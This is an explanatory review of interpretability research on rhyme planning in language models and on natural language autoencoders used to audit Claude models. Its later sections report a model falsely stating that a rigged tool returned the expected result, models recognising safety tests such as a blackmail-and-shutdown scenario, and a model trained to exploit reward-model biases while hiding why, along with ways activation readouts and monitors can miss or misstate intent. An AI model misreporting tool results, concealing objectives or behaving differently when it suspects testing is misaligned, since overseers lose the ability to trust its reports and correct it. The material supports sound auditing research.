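Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete a rhyming couplet. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find a circuit for improvising, in which the model writes a sensible line and selects a word that fits and rhymes only when it reaches the end. This would be a plausible method for a model trained to predict one token at a time.

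In the graph for the word "rabbit", however, features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for the rhyming sound at the line break. These activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". All this happened before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features had positive edges to features at the end of the second line that promote saying "rabbit".

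To find out where the plan took effect, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. In this couplet, the change affected the final word only when they made it at the line break, the only position where the planning features were active.

To count as planning, the choice also has to shape the words before it. The graph for "rabbit" explains only that token, so the researchers traced a second graph, for the word "like". In it, the same "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line leading to the other candidate, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".

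This is the strongest evidence, because it involves features that the model had activated itself. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The lines were usually grammatical and led up to the new word, but they no longer rhymed. The injections show that Haiku will build a line toward a word whose features are active at the line break, but not how often it activates such features unprompted. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Haiku had no plan in the others or the transcoder lacked the right features.

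The edges to "like" and to the final word, together with the interventions, are the evidence that the model planned to use "rabbit". A readout at the line break might also have returned the word, but it would not have shown that the word was a plan.

### The couplet in later Claude models

Researchers have since used other methods to look for planned rhymes in newer Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the J-lens to swap "fight" for "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed an earlier word in the line as well as the rhyme. This supports the Haiku result without relying on a transcoder, which the J-lens doesn't need.

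*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes a single activation in text, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that text. At the line break, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit and also included "habit". It also contained invented material, such as a request for help with a poem, although the prompt contained no such request.

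To test whether Opus 4.6 was using this plan, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and took the difference, Δ, as the direction in which to steer. At the line break, and only at the layer the NLA reads, they replaced the activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

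where α sets the strength of the change relative to the size of the original activation. With a large enough α, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One line ended in "a ferocious mouse".

The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the successes were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The plan may have its main effect at a different layer from the one the NLA reads. It may be spread over several tokens, so changing only the line break would leave part of it in place. Or the second model may rebuild the activation too imprecisely.

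If either of the first two reasons is right, a single activation is too small a unit for this plan, even though its description named the rhyme correctly. If the third is right, the problem is the tool, and the unit may be fine. The published result doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Comparing it with the 70% success rate in Haiku doesn't help much, because the Haiku experiments changed features that write to many layers, used different words and covered 25 poems, while the Opus experiment changed one layer in one couplet.

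### A stricter test for planning

The Haiku study left open how common this behaviour is, and outside researchers can't run the same experiments on a closed model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Several teams have since looked for planned rhymes in such models, using circuit tracing or simpler methods. Their results differ, partly because the teams set different standards for what counts as planning.

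*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gives the most explicit standard. A feature at a given layer and position has to pass two tests:

- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers apply the model's output matrix to the feature's direction, a token that the model will write later appears among the top results.
- **Precursor influence.** When they subtract a multiple of that direction from the residual stream and let the model write on from there, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the future token changes, and the future token no longer appears.

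If a feature passes the first test but affects the future token only immediately before the model writes it, the researchers call this improvisation. They make no judgement when the future token already appears in the prompt, or when the change makes the model write nonsense. Testing every feature would take over 4 million trials for a 100-token prompt, so they first find the smallest set of features that accounts for at least 60% of the next-token prediction, then test features in groups that point toward the same future token.

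Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of its features passed both tests. Features for speech sounds combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", to produce "habit". Features pointing toward that word had an effect only at the final token. So two models can both rhyme the same line well, one apparently by planning and the other by improvising, and the couplet alone doesn't show which method a model used.

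The first test checks for a specific word, which may be too strict for poetry. A model could settle on a sound at the line break, use it to shape the line, and pick the word at the end. These tests would probably classify that as improvisation.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the index 1 near the end of the line of code. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed. With their method, the researchers identified planning in 13 of the 60 tasks that the model solved and improvisation in 11, but could not clearly classify the rest. They found no rule that predicts which strategy the model will use.

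They also tested the base model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tasks it failed, it often planned toward the wrong token. For example, when asked to form the largest possible number from a list of digits, it planned toward "max" and never sorted the digits. A plan that a researcher finds in a model's activations can therefore be a bad one.

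### Larger models, and rhymes fetched late

Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They use "forward planning" to mean that a model's internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, and "backward planning" to mean that the representation shapes the words leading up to it.

When choosing "a" or "an" before a planned noun such as "accountant", the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between. When these models failed, amplifying their features for the planned word fivefold made "an" much more likely, so they seem to have the mechanism but activate it too weakly.

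Planning features, such as one for "accountant", seem to act mostly through intermediate features for choosing an article. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such a feature might instead just happen to point toward "an" in the output, which would involve no reasoning back from the noun. They froze all the other features so that the planning features could act only directly on the output, and the planning features' effect became much smaller.

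The results for couplets were different. The researchers had the models write a second line for each of 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit for this couplet showed little planning at the line break. Partway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line of poetry became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line. There it retrieved features for the "-ayed" sound, which led to "laid". An attribution graph can't explain why attention moved, so the researchers tested that step with separate interventions.

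To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from another couplet. In the largest model, about 40% of the completions ended in the new rhyme, and the words leading up to it often changed too. To check whether the changed words suited the new rhyme better than the original ones, they removed the last word from both versions of the second line and let the model finish each while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both. They conclude that these models plan forward but show little sign of planning backward over a whole line.

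They did find shorter plans. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active a few tokens before the word and seemed to set up a phrase such as "in the night". In ordinary prose, steering with such features led the models, especially the larger ones, to adapt the surrounding phrase to the word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan. During pretraining the model always sees the correct previous words, so even if it fails to prepare for a word, the text before that word already leads up to it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own poor choices, which might encourage more planning. Their experiments don't test this hypothesis, but it is a reason not to assume that today's most capable models plan as little as the ones they studied.

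### Evidence for planning in 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?* (2026). They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models, and found signs of both forward and backward planning in all of them. Their method needs no transcoder. To steer from one rhyme to another, they average the activations at one position over 85 first lines for each rhyme and take the difference between the two averages. They then add 1.5 times that difference at the same position while the model writes.

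Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes. In one example, steering changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, the researchers gave the model only the second line, without its last word, and had it supply one. Only the remaining words could suggest the rhyme. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. The second line's topic might explain some of this, since a line about a storm could lead to "rain" without any plan. But lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates, although the first line, and so presumably the topic, had stayed the same.

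The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they test backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model finished the line, which may have produced the new rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test is more sensitive to small effects of wording. Their result also only had to beat chance, which is easier than showing that a model rebuilt a line around "rabbit". Most likely, many models choose words that slightly favor the rhyme as they write, but planning a whole line around one word is rarer.

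Steering at the last word of the first line may not show when the model chose the rhyme. If the line ends in "sick", adding the difference in activations between "pain" lines and "sick" lines may make the model behave as if it had read "pain". It would then rhyme with "pain" whether it chose the rhyme at once or only at the end of the second line. Steering at the line break is more informative because that token has no sound. If steering there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that token and used it. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

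The researchers traced how the later words get this information in Gemma-2-9B. Throughout the second line, two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they affect the output only at certain points, mostly near the end. The researchers then ran the model without steering and replaced only these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. Later MLP layers turned the information into specific words. Different heads carried the information when the model answered questions instead of writing poetry, so the circuit for planning a rhyme isn't a general planning circuit.

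### Decodable at the line break, but not used there

Ma and Rui say a cell contains a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. They call the cell a causally active planning site if patching it changes the rhyme.

As a control, a probe was trained to predict the token eight places ahead in ordinary text, and it did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average, the probes at the line break did far better. So the models have information about the rhyme at the line break because they are writing poetry, not because they always represent distant words. Probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line in every Gemma-3 model, but only in the larger models of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families.

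Patching the line break had an effect in Gemma-3-27B but not in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, and it had little effect in smaller models. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
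| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

A rhyme can be readable at the line break even if the model doesn't use it there. One explanation is that the line break attends strongly to the word before it and so picks up a copy of that word's sound, which no later part of the model uses. A probe can't distinguish such a copy from a plan, and a probe for deceptive intent could have the same problem.

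In Gemma-3-27B, the token position that affects the rhyme depends on the layer. Patching the last word in early layers changed the rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work around there and had its strongest effect at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. A researcher who patched only the line break at layer 10, or only the last word at layer 40, would miss the effect on the rhyme.

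The researchers traced the handoff to attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Replacing the output of any single head at the line break had no measurable effect, but replacing the five heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the last word changed the rhyme in 46% of completions. In a stricter version, they changed only the last word, recorded what these five heads passed to the line break, and inserted that into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. So a circuit of five heads explains the handoff, though testing the heads one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. An attribution graph would probably also miss part of this mechanism, because it treats these heads' attention to the last word as given.

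The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 of Gemma-3-27B ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui used steering, with far more data, to repeat the comparison of the three largest models and got the same pattern.

A failed patch also doesn't rule out that the model uses the patched position. When the researchers patched the line break in Qwen3-32B, the last word of the first line still carried the original rhyme, and the model could read it from there. The experiment therefore shows that the line break can't override the last word, but the model may still use the line break when the two agree. To test that, a researcher would have to block the direct route from the last word and see whether the model can still rhyme.

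## A misreported tool result, examined with three methods

When researchers infer from a model's activations that it is planning a rhyme, they can check whether the rhyme appears in the text. An intention to deceive usually leaves nothing so definite to check. Anthropic met this problem while auditing Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes misrepresented a tool's output in automated tests. When a tool returned something wrong or surprising, the model typically claimed that the tool had returned the expected result.

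In the example the researchers studied, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt included a note that users could not see tool outputs, for security reasons, and an instruction to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the conflict.

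Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the transcript, translated single activations into text with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and traced an attribution graph. They use the case to show how an NLA can suggest an explanation that researchers then check with another method.

### From an activation to text and back

Both models in an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. One token in this prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its usual vector with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then writes a description made up of four or five short snippets.

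The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss, the average squared distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

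Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer $AV$, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A system that always guessed the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

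A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never encountered one, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. The first descriptions an NLA learns are therefore Claude's guesses, based only on the text, about what another model is computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

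In the main stage of training, which uses no summaries, the verbalizer describes activations, the reconstructor tries to rebuild them from the descriptions, and both learn from the error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it samples, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the NLAs for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the best reconstructions more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-started verbalizer helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

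This objective does not require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

### What each method showed

The transcript alone shows that the report was false, because it contains both numbers. It doesn't explain why the model gave the wrong number. The model might have overlooked the tool's result, or it might have registered the result and hidden it.

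The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 in advance and then attended to that answer instead of the tool's. They also referred to deception and to the report being incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the result.

The attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the user's question, before the model had called the tool, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both influenced the answer, but the earlier calculation did so more strongly.

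When the auditors first examined the transcript, they found active features related to bugs and deception and wondered whether the model meant to mislead the user. But the deception features that Anthropic shows were active on tokens after the answer. Knowing where the features were active was therefore more informative than knowing only that they were active somewhere in the transcript.

Two more readings came from the end of the transcript. On the token after "491", a model trained to describe activations in free text (apparently an early NLA) produced "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?" The model evidently had information about the discrepancy by then. Any careful reader of the transcript would have it too, so these readings are mainly useful for showing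 when the information appears.

### Noticing a discrepancy or planning to deceive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from the timing that Opus 4.6 had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The model chose "491" one column earlier on the grid, so a state that first appears at "491" came too late to have caused that choice.

If the model had planned to deceive the user, then before writing the number it would have represented both the tool's answer and an aim of hiding it, and this would have made 491 more likely. The graph would contain a path from concealment features to the answer, and suppressing those features should have made the model report 492 or mention the conflict. The path in the published graph can instead be explained without such an aim, because a model that has already calculated 491 may well write it whether or not it is trying to mislead anyone.

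The readings could still have missed a plan. The NLA reads one layer, about two-thirds of the way up, so it would not show anything that first arose in later layers during the pass that chose "491". Earlier layers can also hold information that the NLA's layer conveys poorly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and injected concepts at layer 12. The NLA reported these concepts more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24.

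The graph has a different weakness, because it shows that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's but not why the model attended to it more strongly. An aim of hiding 492 could in principle have caused that stronger attention. Neither account of the case reports an intervention that would help settle this. Researchers could, for example, suppress the "ends in 91" features on the question and see whether the model then reports 492. If it still reported 491, that would count against the explanation based on an earlier calculation.

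The timing argument also covers only the number. After writing "491", the model could have added that the tool had returned a different number, and by then its activations contained signs of the discrepancy. A graph for the token "491" can't explain why the model didn't add that correction. Leaving a false statement uncorrected after noticing it may also be deceptive, and any such deception here would begin where the references to deception begin. The case might even count as a knowing falsehood under the standard of Hollinsworth and colleagues, since the tool had just returned 492.

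Bazzani and Mossing studied a similar behaviour in Qwen3-8B. They gave the model clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a fact or status without saying so. NLA descriptions sometimes referred to the invention, in phrases such as "mock license records", and did so about equally often throughout the invented passage. The researchers then averaged the activations over a window of tokens before describing them. References to the invention became more common as the window grew, then less common once the window was longer than the invented passage.

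This pattern suggests that the signal belongs mostly to the false passage itself, as it seems to in the Opus case. It is weak evidence against advance planning, since the experiment was not designed to look for a plan and its results varied a lot between training runs. An earlier calculation still seems the most likely explanation for the number 491, but the omission of 492 is harder to explain.

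### False details and recurring themes

The assistant's answer, 491, was the right answer to the sum and wrong only as a report of what the tool had returned. One of the descriptions in the system card has the assistant "attempting to provide a subtly wrong answer". This captures the general theme of a false report, but the case depends on the difference between a wrong answer and a false report of the tool's result, which the description blurs.

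This kind of error is common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims in each description and check them against the text. Claims about themes were accurate more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the context. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

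The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several tokens.

The rigged-tool case partly passes this check, since signs of deception appear both at the answer and after it. But neighbouring activations share much of their content, so a verbalizer could presumably make the same mistake at each of them. A real state that lasts for only one token would also fail the check, so a brief intention just before the answer would be easy to dismiss as noise.

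They also tested whether the reconstructor could help identify false claims. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. All of these tests concern claims about the input text, so they don't show how often an NLA is right about what a model intends.

The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Given a vector that represents two conflicting numbers and a report to a user, it could add the idea of deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that NLAs can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm a model uses. Yet the most useful NLA text in this case suggested such a process, in which the model retrieved an earlier answer. A description of one activation can suggest that explanation, but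 only the graph connected the question, the tool result and the answer.

### Good reconstructions from bad descriptions

Several critics have asked whether a high reconstruction score is evidence that a description is true. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing one specific claim at a time with a false one. Reconstruction from the original descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But replacing a claim noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the real share is probably higher. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little damage, while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, which suggests that the score depends mainly on the gist.

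Dingeto also found private codes in synthetic tests with known ground truth. These codes were false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on, but that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their Claude NLAs, where paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But an NLA can mislead without a private code if the topic gives the reconstructor most of the information it needs.

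Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Let σ be a reversible rule that swaps each possible description for another. If the verbalizer applies σ to everything it writes, and the reconstructor undoes σ before reading, then

$$(AR \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ AV) = AR \circ AV.$$

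The reconstructions are identical, so every score based on them is too, but a person now reads different claims. If σ swapped descriptions of a noticed discrepancy with descriptions of a planned deception, the score would not change. A good score therefore can't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Whether NLAs that score well in practice also tend to produce more accurate descriptions remains an open question.

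An experiment that Denamganaï cites shows that the gap can be large. Researchers warm-started one NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions and gave another a normal warm start. After reinforcement learning, the first reached an FVE of 0.68 and the second 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The experiment used a small model, and the Claude NLAs appear to make true claims much more often. Still, reinforcement learning did little to correct the bad start, so an NLA's truthfulness may depend heavily on the summaries it learned from.

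Denamganaï also measured directly how much the descriptions help a reader. For each of about a hundred conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts of what was in it, then made false rivals by changing one or two claims. A second language model had to pick out the true account using only an NLA description. Since some rivals are easy to reject without any evidence, Denamganaï compared its score with the score it got using a description from an unrelated conversation:

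$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score with unrelated evidence}}{1 - \text{score with unrelated evidence}}$$

The gain was 12% for an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for one on Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript instead of the description, it was 92–100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from. This matters for the rigged tool because "noticed the discrepancy" and "planned to deceive" are also competing accounts that fit the same conversation and would share most of their wording.

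The transcript can't show what the model intended, so Denamganaï ran another test on a question that only the model's processing could answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and Denamganaï asked the same questions without the hint to find out whether it had caused the answers. In both models, a linear probe could recover this from the activation. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models reading them recovered little about its role. A description may therefore omit a cause that a probe can find in the activation, and a reading of the tokens before "491" could miss a plan in the same way.

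Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Their changes to the NLA improved most of its scores but not its ability to tell whether a hint had influenced an answer. They suspect a different cause, that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe suggests that this information was available in at least some cases, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

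### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. To rebuild an activation, a description only has to identify it, not correctly explain what it does. In their example, a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. The second part could be false, and replacing it with a true claim would change the score only if the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

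The same could apply to the text at "491". The conflicting numbers and the theme of a false report might be enough to identify the activation. The reconstruction score doesn't show whether the state is an intention, a recognition of error or an association with stories about deception.

Interventions can narrow down the role of a state. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA description at one token to refer to a penalty instead of a reward, then steered with the difference, as they had with the planned rhyme. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers as the answer to give. Šekrst and Geld accept that this connects the state to the choice, but not that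 it shows the state is a belief, because a representation of the task's instructions could respond in the same way.

They also object that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the method as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text", which could lead a regulator to treat a description as testimony, or the absence of one as proof that the model did nothing wrong. The same announcement warns that descriptions can be wrong and says that Anthropic tries to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

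Šekrst and Geld agree with that advice, but point out that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden objectives and strategic deception, the behaviours auditors most want to detect. In the rigged-tool case, the graph provided a check on where 491 came from. The claim that the model regarded its own report as deceptive is harder to test. One could edit the descriptions after "491" to remove references to deception, steer with the difference, and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to admit that the tool returned 492.

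## Which tokens and layers reveal unspoken test awareness and a hidden objective

In the rigged-tool case, the researchers knew which token to examine because the false number was in the transcript. An auditor looking for something the model never wrote has to choose among thousands of tokens and dozens of layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran two audits with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in which these choices strongly affected the result. They looked first for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and then for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a smaller Claude model.

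### Fifty random tokens per transcript

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently. Developers usually notice that a model has recognised a test only when it writes down its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

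To find out how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. The NLA described the activation at each token, at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and a language model graded whether each description showed awareness of a test. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions did. The grader had to distinguish descriptions that refer to a test from those that only describe exam-like text. "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" counted as awareness, because GPQA is a well-known benchmark, while a mention of an Indian chemistry exam format did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 97%.

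As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding. It flagged two, both about designing evaluations, and they took this 4% as a rough noise floor. The procedure flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations they tested, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

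With only 50 control transcripts, two flags are compatible with a true flag rate from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% is hard to distinguish from the coding control, though 26% is clearly higher. It's also unclear what a flag means, because a description that names SWE-bench may show that the model recognised a familiar format without inferring that it was being tested.

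The model's belief is not observable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. They steered the model toward or away from a direction associated with testing, and the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. This is fairly weak evidence, because they added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a casual message from someone in a lab. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several differences were within noise. They conclude that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, but that a figure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

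### The chance of hitting a brief sign

Suppose a fraction $f$ of a response's tokens carry a sign of awareness, and the NLA reports the sign with probability $s$ when it reads one of them. If there are no false alarms, the chance that $k$ random reads flag the transcript is approximately

$$P(\text{flag}) = 1 - (1 - fs)^k.$$

If 20 of 4,000 tokens carry the sign and the NLA always reports it, then $fs$ is 0.005, and the probability that an audit of 50 reads will find it is $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or about 22%. If the NLA reported the sign only half the time, the probability would drop to about 12%.

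False alarms add up in the same way. If one description in a thousand wrongly suggests awareness, 50 reads will flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of transcripts that contain no awareness. The rate must be lower for ordinary conversations, since Anthropic's figure of less than 1% implies fewer than about two false alarms per 10,000 descriptions. But the two flagged coding transcripts suggest that flags depend on the topic, so an average rate could mislead for transcripts that discuss testing.

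Taking more samples makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. With 600 reads, the chance of hitting at least one of the 20 tokens rises to 95%, but at one false alarm per thousand reads, 45% of clean transcripts would also be flagged. Requiring two positive descriptions instead of one would reduce that to about 12% and still catch at least 80% of the transcripts with the sign.

The length of the response also matters. If the same 20 tokens were in a 400-token answer, 50 reads would find at least one of them more than 90% of the time. Differences between evaluations may therefore partly reflect response length, and a long agent run could score low only because the sign is a small part of it.

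Some states last long enough that random sampling would easily find them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five of these transcripts and found that the NLA's explanations persistently mentioned the language well before the model wrote anything in it. This clue led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

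### More awareness in the text than in the readout

The blackmail test was the only evaluation in which the model wrote about being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the only one in which the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a grader reading the text. Sampling partly explains the NLA's lower count, because the model's remark is a short passage in a response of several thousand tokens, and 50 random reads will often miss it.

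However, the researchers also read the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such remarks, and those didn't show awareness either. So even an NLA run on every token might have missed some of these cases. The information may be stronger at another layer, or the NLA may have left it out of its descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't resolve this question.

Linear probes, a simpler method, show that results can depend heavily on the combination of layer and token. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained probes to distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts at each layer of several models. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation prompt scores higher than a random deployment prompt, where 0.5 is chance. At the last token of Nemotron3-49B, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in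 the rest. When they averaged the probe's score over tokens, the middle layers also separated the two kinds of prompt. Someone who read only the last token in a middle layer would have concluded that the model doesn't represent the difference. A probe that works in the earliest layers may be responding to the wording of the prompts rather than to awareness of being tested.

### A hidden objective that depends on the layer

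Language models are often trained to give answers that a reward model scores highly. In earlier work, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without admitting why.

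Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on this model at a layer just before the midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model biases. They read the activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, where that feature was also often active. They used nine prompts, from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe. As the NLA's training progressed, its descriptions generally mentioned exploiting reward models more often, and some named the Oxford study.

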